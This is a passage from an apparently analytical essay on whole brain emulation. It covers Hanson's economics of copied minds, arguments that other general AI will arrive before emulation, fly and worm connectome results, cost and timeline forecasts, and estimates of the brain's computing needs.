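The leading group would then try to make its emulation cheaper. Engineers would look for shortcuts in the simulation, checking each time that the emulation was still sane. Hanson expected them to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily, and then to find further savings hard to come by. A few important insights would help, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements. These add up faster than one might think. If each improvement cuts the running cost by 5%, then $n$ of them leave a fraction

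$$0.95^{\,n}$$

of the original cost, and 135 are enough to reduce it a thousandfold. An emulation that cost $10,000 an hour to run would then cost $10.

Sales of emulations would start when running one cost much less than the pay in some profession whose members were available for scanning. Even then, Hanson allowed months or years for regulators to approve emulations and for customers to get used to them.

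### Copies, wages and growth

After that, copying changes the labour market. Suppose a job pays $50 an hour and an emulation that can do it costs $5 an hour to run. Anyone who supplies another copy makes $45 an hour, so people keep supplying copies until the pay falls almost to $5. In a passage that Econlib reprinted, Hanson calls this outcome "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For an emulation, subsistence is the full cost of the computer hardware it runs on. Hanson acknowledges he is assuming that enough emulations are willing to be copied and that emulations do not organise to avoid competing with one another. Biological humans could not live on such wages. He expects them to retire on their investments, which would support only the people who have some.

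Cheap copying would also remove what Hanson considers the main limit on growth. Factories can quickly make more machines but not more workers, and Hanson points out in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) that a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. If factories could make the workers too, the economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on this scenario ("em" is his term for an emulation), he suggests that the economy might double every month or so.

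He bases that figure on manufacturing and on history. In a passage that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories need about one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality and value to their own. In his talk *The Age of Em*, he projects forward the jumps in growth that came with earlier eras, and again gets an economy that doubles about monthly.

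Neither is strong evidence. There have been only three such eras (foraging, farming and industry), and Hanson calls the biggest past changes "a weak basis for expectations". The manufacturing estimate is more concrete, but emulations need advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and a chip plant is much harder to reproduce than a machine shop. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall.

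The growth he forecasts does not require better minds. Total output $Y$ is the number of workers $N$ times the output of each worker $y$, so the growth rates add:

$$Y = N\,y, \qquad g_Y = g_N + g_y.$$

In Hanson's scenario, most of the growth comes from $g_N$, the growth in the number of emulations. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, and it could grow this much even if the last worker were an exact copy of the first.

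Speed does not change that conclusion. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. One emulation at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs as much as 1,000 at human speed, and employers choose whichever suits the job. He expects the typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience about 83 years in a calendar month. If the economy doubled every month, the emulation would see it double once in those 83 years, whereas ours doubles about every fifteen years. Growth would therefore feel slower to the emulation than it does to us, and Hanson says the typical emulation would find its world more stable than we find ours.

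### Why Hanson expects the minds to stay human

The main reason is that people could copy a brain without understanding it well enough to improve it. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares emulation to moving old software onto new hardware. A programmer can do that without reading the old program, but would then struggle to improve it.

In his 2012 talk, he describes an emulation in the early period as "a big opaque black box" that people either use or don't. They can't combine parts from different emulations, merge two copies that have had different experiences, or extract the part that handles music and use it for music. He treats this as a simplifying assumption and accepts that such things may become possible later.

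In 2008 Hanson agreed that emulations would open up a huge range of ways to expand and reorganise minds, and that a rich economy would explore them. But he thought that, as with innovation in general, people would make the easy improvements first, and his own experience in AI research led him to expect the rest to be "very hard to crack". This is more a judgement than an argument, and someone with different experience could reasonably disagree.

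The average worker would still be much more able than today's. Employers would copy the people who did best, so Hanson expects most emulations to come from about a thousand original humans with the ability and drive of Olympic medalists, billionaires or heads of state. This selection would raise the average greatly without producing AI+, because no worker would be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

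Organisations could improve as well. Hanson gives the example of a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four direct subordinates. The 21 managers in the top three levels spend most of their time in meetings, trying to coordinate with each other. One emulation running 21 times as fast could do all 21 jobs with far fewer meetings, since it would have no other top managers to coordinate with. Its subordinates could speed up temporarily whenever they had to talk to it. This advantage over any human firm comes entirely from being able to choose how fast each mind runs.

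### Would employers leave the minds alone?

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's scenario contradicted itself. Commenting on the 2008 essay, he argued that any technology able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also be powerful enough to upgrade them. He doubted that engineers could find such large efficiency gains in software they did not understand.

Hanson answered that the savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. This is a good answer if, for example, the first emulation simulates chemical reactions inside each neuron and engineers find that they can leave most of them out. They would learn which details don't matter to thought, but little about how to improve it. The answer is weaker for the shortcut that Bostrom considered in 1998, in which a simpler unit replaces about a thousand neurons.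 To build that unit, engineers would need to know what the group of neurons does, which would put them much closer to being able to improve it.

Alexander's review raises a similar problem from the employer's side. Like Shulman, Alexander expects researchers to experiment on large numbers of copies. Hanson's book allows for some "mind tweaks", such as one that reduces interest in sex. Alexander thinks these would come almost immediately and go much further. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, with no body to suffer the side effects, or control the worker's sense of reward. He expects this to produce workers who think only about the task in front of them.

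In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the parts of the mind Alexander would remove are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. People who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who maintain their working relationships, which love and sex can help form. Since these features helped our ancestors compete, Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to discard them and start again. He makes this claim only about the early emulation era and offers no assurances about the long term.

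One of Hanson's readers responded that a small improvement would be enough to take over an industry. If somebody modified an emulation to do the same work with 10% less processing power, every company would want copies of it, and its designers could charge 5% of the copies' wages as a licence fee. The point is stronger in Hanson's economy than in ours, because when wages are close to running costs, a 10% saving determines who gets the work. Hanson's assumptions imply that a great many people would be looking for useful changes, though he gives good reasons to think they would be hard to find.

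Even so, Alexander's workers are not superintelligent. They are more obedient and focused than ordinary people, and perhaps less able to have new ideas. If he is right, Hanson's emulations would soon stop being recognisably human, but they would not necessarily become cleverer. Yudkowsky's objection is more serious for the question of strong superintelligence.

### After the emulation era

Yudkowsky also complained that the scenario was "just more of the same but faster" and did not amount to a singularity. The description is fair, and it is why Hanson's forecast is useful here. Hanson predicts a faster transformation than many believers in superintelligence do, with trillions of emulations and an economy thousands of times larger within a year or so, but his forecast doesn't depend on a mind that is better than human in kind. Evidence that emulation would change the world quickly is therefore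 not yet evidence that it would lead to strong superintelligence.

But Hanson expects the emulation era in his book to last perhaps a year or two, "after which something even stranger may follow". In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says of the next stage, "I know not what". It could include strong superintelligence, which would make his forecast consistent with Chalmers's, since Chalmers only requires AI+ to follow AI within decades. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether time is measured as biological humans or emulations experience it. Two years is very soon for biological humans, but an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as two thousand years, which is a long time for its descendants to go without fundamentally improving themselves.

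In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson later argued that the software in our brains has been at a disadvantage because it runs only on slow biological hardware. Once it runs on the same computers as other software, it may compete well, partly because language, firms and law already fit it. When he polled his Twitter followers in 2017, only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software people write now. They mostly expected entirely new kinds to appear and win. Hanson doesn't deny that our descendants will change a great deal, but he sees no specific reason why software of human origin should be a worse starting point than the known alternatives.

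He has also become less definite about emulation coming first. In the 2016 book he guessed that emulations would be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, and that they would arrive within roughly a century. In a later statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, but that emulations or something less like us might cause it instead. He adds that a further transition could come a year or two later. He has not dropped the original scenario, and in 2026 the Foresight Institute recorded his talk on it, *The Age of EM*.

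## The case that another kind of AI arrives first

Bostrom, Chalmers and Hanson all ask what would follow once somebody had a working emulation. Other forecasters expect another kind of general AI to arrive first and do much of the work of building the first emulation. In that case, any strong superintelligence that appeared around the same time as the first emulation would probably not have been developed from an emulated brain.

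One argument for this view is that to emulate a whole brain, researchers must learn how its parts work, and AI developers could use that knowledge long before it was complete. The other is that machine learning has already produced systems with a wide range of abilities, while the people trying to emulate brains are still working on worms and flies.

### Useful parts before a working whole

Bostrom made the neuroscience argument briefly in 2014, when he predicted that work on emulation would probably lead first to brain-inspired AI. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the argument much further. Its author thinks general AI would most likely wipe out humanity and so wants to discourage research that brings it closer, but the forecast doesn't depend on that belief.

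An emulation has to get many things right, including how neurons fire, how their connections change, and how slower processes such as gene activity alter a cell over hours. Some of these are much harder to study than others, so researchers will understand some parts of the brain years before the rest. In the essay, a partial emulation is a program that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it is only an accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

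If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns but not how hormones and inborn drives steer it, they still couldn't emulate a person. An AI developer, however, could put the learning rule into an existing system and fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning, because the result wouldn't need to be human. The essay therefore argues that any project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem would probably cause trouble, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

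Researchers building an emulation would be tempted to take the same shortcut. If they can't measure some property of neurons, they can train a network to fill the gap. But training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to be useful in the way a particular human brain is. The more gaps they fill this way, the more their emulation becomes an ordinary AI with some parts copied from a human brain.

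Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggests that a project might copy a brain without learning anything that others could use, since an emulation's builders need only the local rules by which each part changes, not an understanding of the whole. But those rules include the brain's learning rules, which are what an AI developer would most like to have. According to the essay, pure copying is possible in theory, for example with a scanner that recorded every atom, but probably not in practice, because proposals for reducing the resources that emulation needs usually involve finding out which details to leave out.

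Some people in the field want to find these rules. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) says his emulation company, Eon Systems, aims partly to discover the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented. Another company, Flourish, has about $500 million and is collecting brain data to look for the brain's core algorithm.

The history of AI gives this argument little support so far, since engineers have mostly done without the brain's learning rules, which Bostrom counted on in 1998. The essay acknowledges that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. That may be true, but the argument then depends on what researchers would find if they came close to emulation, which nobody has done.

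Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work the essay cites, agrees with it about projects to emulate a whole human brain but disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, and that neuroscientists have already published a great deal about small patches of it. A map of the whole brain would, in his view, add little to what they know about the cortex, especially as it shows the connections at one moment and not how they changed. He expects it to reveal much more about the regions that produce inborn drives such as loneliness. These regions contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, and researchers characterise only about ten of those groups a year. Knowing how they work might help people give an AI humane motives, but would do much less to make it clever.

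Byrnes also thinks that emulating a brain without understanding it is hopelessly impractical. By his account, even the fastest computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. If brains are similar, someone will have to understand the brain's algorithms before an emulation can run at a useful speed, and by then they could use those algorithms to build an AI directly. He is more pessimistic about emulation on this point than the essay is.

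As other AI improves, the insights that leak from neuroscience matter less. If an emulation would have an ability that existing AI lacks, developers have a reason to extract that ability from a partial emulation. If it would not, nobody needs an emulation to reach general AI. Either way, the first general AI is unlikely to be a complete emulation.

### General AI without a brain

The general-purpose AI systems of late 2026, none of which is a copy of a brain, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They also write prose, translate, and answer questions about medicine and law.

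Whether models like GPT-5 already count as general AI depends on how strictly one reads the definition. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in 2025, which was a serious gap, but developers have only a few abilities left to add or improve. Brain emulation would supply all of them at once, but it has not produced any yet.

Part of the explanation is that machine learning can work from what people produce. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led a recent review of emulation research, says that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. An emulation also has to reproduce the underlying mechanism. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model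 would probably make up a memory. An emulation of the diarist would remember the event, or say that it couldn't.

For most jobs an employer doesn't need the diarist's memories, and the data for imitation are far easier to get than the data for emulation. Developers could train language models on text that people had already put online, but nobody has a comparable record of neural activity. The largest recordings of a mouse's brain sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce about 700 times as much data for a mouse and 860,000 times as much for a human.

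### From worms to a crumb of human cortex

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the state of emulation in five species. With results from 2026 added, the position is roughly this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete since 1986 | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
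| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete brain in 2024, with nerve cord in 2026 | Whole brain with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Full number of neurons, with guessed wiring |

Critics of brain emulation usually point to the poor results with the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists mapped its wiring four decades ago and have since mapped about ten more individuals. Yet the most advanced whole-worm model, BAAIWorm, reproduces only simple movement, cannot learn, and does not represent any particular worm. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that critics read too much into these results, because even a small nervous system can be very hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its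 own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in an immobilised worm and fewer than a third in one that can move.

This is a fair defence of the people who study worms, but it doesn't make emulation look closer. Researchers need recordings of living neurons as well as a wiring map to work out how strongly one neuron affects another, how long the signal takes and how each cell responds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, but too slowly to detect individual nerve impulses.

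Zebrafish may offer the best chance of progress. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. They can now test how well its wiring predicts its activity, which matters because an emulation has to predict activity from wiring.

The gap is much wider in mammals. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and current projects aim to map volumes about ten times as large. Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. The human sample came from the temporal cortex, and researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

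Headlines about simulations of the entire human brain don't refer to brain emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. They had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The project showed that computers can handle a network of that size, but it did not copy the researcher's brain.

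Recording a brain's activity will probably remain harder than mapping its structure. Technicians can take as long as they like to map a dead brain, but they have to record from a living animal, where light doesn't penetrate far and electrodes damage tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to use fish and flies to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the method to mammals. Schons calls this speculative, and a human emulation probably depends on it.

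### Has anybody uploaded a fly?

Emulation looks most advanced in the fly, and in March 2026 Andregg announced that Eon Systems had uploaded one. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for pieces of banana while a digital brain flickered beside it. Andregg put its behavioural accuracy at 91% but did not explain in the announcement what Eon had measured.

Eon had combined two models that other researchers had built. The first was a model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, based on a map of 139,255 neurons. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly. This is impressive because the team had put in so little besides the wiring. The second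 model was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains how the brain model and the virtual body fit together. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software reads a few hand-picked neurons and turns their activity into a command for the body, such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

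NeuroMechFly's controllers had already been trained to move the six legs, so the brain model did not compute those movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video. The brain model may have been doing something fly-like, but we can't tell from the video.

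Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed the problem clearly in *The digital sphinx*. They took a network based on the worm's wiring and trained a second network to translate its activity into commands for a fly's body. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so the walking came from the training. The preprint appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

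Andregg had mentioned some of the limitations himself, including that the fly couldn't form long-term memories, and he told The Verge that he doesn't regard uploading as all or nothing. By that standard, Shiu's model would already have been a partial upload before Eon used it. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who advises Eon, says he had warned the company not to use the word without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, responded by calling for agreed tests of success.

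A better map followed in September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a complete connectome of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and it includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Within days people had connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined such demonstrations and found that most of those with available code did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. The Beat Saber player had learned one song and made little use of visual input. Mineault is enthusiastic about the science but says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

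### Why a brain with fixed synapses cannot learn

The fly models share a limitation that would matter far more in a human emulation. Their synapses never change. In the simple kind of neuron that Shiu's team used, each cell has a voltage $V_i$, which follows a rule of this form:

$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t).$$

Here $s_j(t)$ is the signal arriving from neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Otherwise the voltage leaks back towards its resting value at a speed set by $\tau$, which is typically tens of milliseconds.

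If the strengths $w_{ij}$ are fixed, an experience can change only the voltages and the signals already travelling round the network. With $\tau$ at 20 milliseconds, less than one part in 20,000 of a change in voltage remains after a fifth of a second. Loops of neurons can keep a signal going for longer, as when someone holds a phone number in mind. Once the activity dies away, the network is the same as before, so it will respond to the same event in the same way however often the event occurs.

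Learning needs a second rule that changes the strengths. The Hebbian rule that Bostrom expected to find in the brain can be as simple as

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \eta\,s_i\,s_j,$$

where $\eta$ sets the rate of learning. Real synapses are more complicated. Some changes last seconds and others last for hours, and over days the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. Sleep, stress and drugs affect the process as well.

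Researchers have no good way to measure these rules in a working brain. To see how a synapse changes over a week, they would have to look at it repeatedly in fine detail, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. They can grow neurons in a dish and examine different ones at different times, but neurons in a brain may not behave the same way. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly at first and then behave more and more abnormally.

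*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects a human emulation with fixed synapses to resemble its original for perhaps thirty seconds and to go wrong within ten minutes, because thinking through anything difficult involves forming new memories and concepts. Such an emulation might still be useful, since language models are useful even though developers usually stop adjusting the models' connections after training. But the paper guesses that an emulation that lasted one minute would be about as useful as a language model, which we already have.

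### Schons's dates and prices

The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that paying people to check the software's tracing would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks researchers could map one in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces the checking about eightyfold. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to around twenty times its size, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can make each neuron easier to trace by labeling it with its own combination of proteins.

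Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, so the first human emulation might not arrive until the 2090s.

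Even the early end of that range assumes that equipment prices will fall. Schons calculates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars at today's prices, so a total in the tens of billions requires cheaper equipment. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, which would produce generic brains without any one person's memories or personality, whereas Hanson's forecasts involve copies of particular skilled workers. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064, which is well within Schons's range.

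For emulation to come first on these dates, machine learning would have to go at least another twenty years without reaching general AI. Someone who thinks today's systems lack a basic ingredient of intelligence could believe this, but it is much harder to believe after 2026 than when Bostrom and Hanson began writing about emulation.

### If general AI had to build it

Schons's dates assume that mostly human researchers do the work. General AI could greatly shorten the path to brain emulation by quickly checking wiring maps, designing experiments and writing better simulations. But it would still have to wait for living cells to grow and for chemicals to soak through tissue.

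The slow steps come roughly one after another:

| Step | Likely time | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Technicians must scan a whole brain, run it and compare behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | The tissue needs weeks of preparation before imaging |

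The whole sequence would take about six months if some steps overlapped and none failed, but more than a year is more likely. These are rough guesses, though the reasons for delay are solid. Researchers need at least two batches of neurons, one to find the rules and another to check them. The mouse has to come first because scanning destroys the brain. If technicians discovered afterwards that they should have stained for another protein, they could not go back and do it.

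Imaging a human brain in a year would also require about 16,000 microscopes, even if engineers combined the fastest existing optics with the best methods of swelling tissue. Finishing in three months would require 64,000, and manufacturers make only a few hundred such instruments a year. A general AI could presumably organise factories to make more, but it would have to build the factories first.

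Testing may take longer still. Checking whether an emulation stays sane for a year requires running it for a simulated year, which takes a real year if it runs at about human speed. Cautious builders might also want to test an emulated monkey.

A better scanner might avoid some of this, but it would have to extract a few thousand trillion bytes of detail from deep inside a solid organ. No existing method can do that to a living brain. A superintelligence could invent a method that beats this timetable, but then superintelligence would already exist before the first brain emulation.

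A year or two is a short delay by Chalmers's standards, since he uses "soon" to mean decades, but it is a long time in machine learning. The score Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 was roughly double the one they gave GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. If progress continued at anything like that rate, then by the time the first emulation was running, AI would be well beyond the system that had started building it.

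### Would an emulation be worth running?

A brain emulation would have to compete with AI that engineers had designed for the same work. Evolution built the brain under biological limits that engineers don't face, and much of the brain controls a body or serves other purposes that are irrelevant to a job like drafting contracts. A faithful emulation inherits all of this. Engineers building an AI lawyer can leave out whatever a lawyer doesn't need and use learning methods that no cell could carry out. An emulation might also cost far more to run than it costs to employ the person it copied.

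Hanson argues that copying drives pay down to running costs. If another kind of AI does the same job more cheaply, pay would fall to that AI's running costs, and an emulation could not earn enough to cover its own. Hanson also sees a good fit between human-like software and human institutions, but this would help emulations less than he suggests, because language models learned from human writing and already have some of the same advantage.

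Engineers could train a smaller network that needs less computing power to run to imitate an emulation. This would probably work for a few seconds of behaviour. To capture how someone's beliefs develop over years, they might first have to run the full emulation for years, and the smaller network would still have some of the brain's inefficiencies.

People might want emulations for other reasons, such as surviving their own deaths or having a particular person's judgement available. Andregg hopes uploading will let humans keep up with superintelligent AI without losing their own values. These are good reasons to make an emulation, but they don't make it the quickest route to a better mind. A developer who wanted a better mind would probably improve the AI that was already ahead, which would also be easier to alter than a copied brain. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* similarly proposes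 that emulation will never be a lasting stage in the development of AI.

### What could change the order

Today's AI is already speeding up emulation research. PATHFINDER, for example, removed most of a cost that had made mapping a mouse brain seem absurd. Schons doubts that such gains will compound across dozens of interdependent steps, many of them done in a wet lab. If he is wrong, emulation will arrive earlier than he expects, but probably with the help of AI that is close to general, so the speedup would not necessarily change whether emulation or another kind of AI comes first.

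Emulation might also need less detail than cautious neuroscientists think. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that artificial networks keep working when engineers remove connections or add noise, and that brains, which evolved in noisy conditions, should be at least as robust. Individual neurons may also matter less in larger brains. Another reader answered that systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't tend to cancel out. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes signalling in the same way throughout the brain and has dramatic effects. The first reader replied that researchers could catch an error of that size in a small sample of neurons. Only experiments can settle how many systematic errors there are, and the fish and fly projects are the obvious place to run them.

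Funding is another uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. A field that small could presumably move faster with more funding, but training people and building laboratories would take years, and machine learning would keep advancing in the meantime.

The most serious reply is that emulation could arrive first if other AI work were halted. Governments might ban further development of advanced AI as too dangerous but allow research on emulation. Some people would welcome this, because an emulated human would start with human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a true emulation would be very helpful to humanity, and accepts that a crash programme could make sense under some conditions.

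The halt would have to last long enough. If it began now, emulation researchers would have roughly today's tools, and on Schons's optimistic date they would need about 22 years. Suppose the ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The probability that it survived would be

$$0.95^{22} \approx 0.32,$$

or about one in three. If governments waited until general AI existed and then used it to build emulations without improving it further, two years might be enough, and the same ban would have a 90% chance of lasting. But then another kind of AI would already have arrived first.

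The ban would also have to cover the right research. If partial emulations can make other AI more capable, a large emulation programme would keep producing the kind of knowledge the ban was meant to hold back. Governments could restrict access to that knowledge, but this would slow the programme down. Byrnes's distinction would be useful here because wiring maps may reveal much less than a working model of how the cortex learns, although an emulation that can think for more than a few minutes needs both.

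## How fast an emulated brain could run

Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an emulation on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, but he assumed that the fast computer would be available. The largest brain simulations with known speeds run tens of times slower than a living brain, even though they use simplified neurons and guessed wiring. On the AI chips of the early 2020s, a detailed emulation would probably run at about human speed and cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Whether the first emulation would be faster or cheaper to run depends on how much detail it needs and how much computer memory and networks have improved by then.

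### What signal speed shows

Signals travel at about 100 metres a second along a fast nerve fibre and about 200 million metres a second through an optical cable, which is two million times faster. People who expect digital minds to think a million times faster than ours often point to this ratio.

The ratio limits how long a message spends travelling, but it says nothing about how much calculation has to happen between messages. A brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, each as its own small processor. A computer chip has to work through millions of simulated neurons before it can move on to the next moment. The time a computer needs to advance an emulation by one step is roughly

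$$t_{\text{step}} = t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{communicate}},$$

and faster signals shorten only the second term.

Even for communication, the advantage is much smaller than two million, because computers are larger than brains. A fast nerve signal crosses ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond. Light in a cable crosses a 100-metre machine hall in half a microsecond, so the advantage is only a factor of 2,000. To get the full factor of two million, engineers would have to build a computer the size of a brain. Switching equipment also adds delay. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Light could travel over 200 metres of cable in that time.

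Many nerve fibres carry signals much more slowly than 100 metres a second, so an emulation limited only by signal delays could still run hundreds of times faster than a person. Doing the calculations fast enough is the harder problem.

### How much computing a brain needs

Bostrom's 1998 estimate multiplies the number of neurons in a brain by the synapses on each neuron, the signals that cross each synapse per second, and the bits in each signal.

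$$10^{11} \times (5\times10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 = 2.5\times10^{17}$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and thought the true value could not be much higher. His signalling rate now looks far too high, since neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second on average. At one signal a second, the same calculation gives $2.5\times10^{15}$ operations per second. But he also counted each bit as a single operation, and modelling how a synapse responds takes more than one operation per bit.

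Moravec scaled up his estimate of $10^{14}$ operations per second from the computing a robot needs to find the edges in an image, as the retina does. His estimate allows only about 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. Bostrom reported in 2005 that a similar calculation for the early stages of hearing gave the same answer. But seeing edges and hearing tones are among the brain's best understood functions, and nobody knows how to write an equally efficient program for the rest.

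In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. This estimate is for a machine as capable as a brain, and would apply to an emulation only if somebody found a much less computationally demanding way to reproduce what a particular brain does.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the full range of its estimates as $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in the roadmap's workshop found three levels most plausible, which need $10^{18}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOPS. The lowest uses simple neurons that add up their inputs and fire. The middle one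 models the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and the highest adds the cell's chemistry.

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out a more recent example, which they call "moderately complex". It divides each neuron into five compartments, with equations for the electrical currents in each, and lets synapses grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use. The data behind their report put the cost of a human brain at about $1.4\times10^{19}$:

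$$\underbrace{(8.6\times10^{10})(3.45\times10^{6})}_{\text{neurons}} + \underbrace{(1.7\times10^{14})(8\times10^{4})}_{\text{synapses}} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

Their website agrees: Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give a rounded figure of $10^{19}$.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What the computer has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | The brain's functions, using efficient programs |
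| Carlsmith | $10^{15}$ | The brain's performance at its tasks |
| Bostrom, 1998 | $10^{17}$ | Every signal at every synapse, crudely |
| Roadmap, simple neurons | $10^{18}$ | Neurons that add up inputs and fire |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | $1.4\times10^{19}$ | Five-compartment neurons and short-term synaptic change |
| Roadmap, electrical detail | $10^{22}$ | Currents throughout each neuron |
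| Roadmap, chemical detail | $10^{25}$ | Those currents and the cell's chemistry |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation in the five-compartment model, because the computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second whether or not a signal has arrived. Engineers can avoid most of this by updating a synapse only when it receives a signal. Each update then takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but if each synapse receives one signal a second, the total falls more than fortyfold, to about $3\times10^{17}$ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large reductions from this method, but warn that the reductions shrink when many neurons fire at once. The neurons still need constant updating, because their voltages change continuously.

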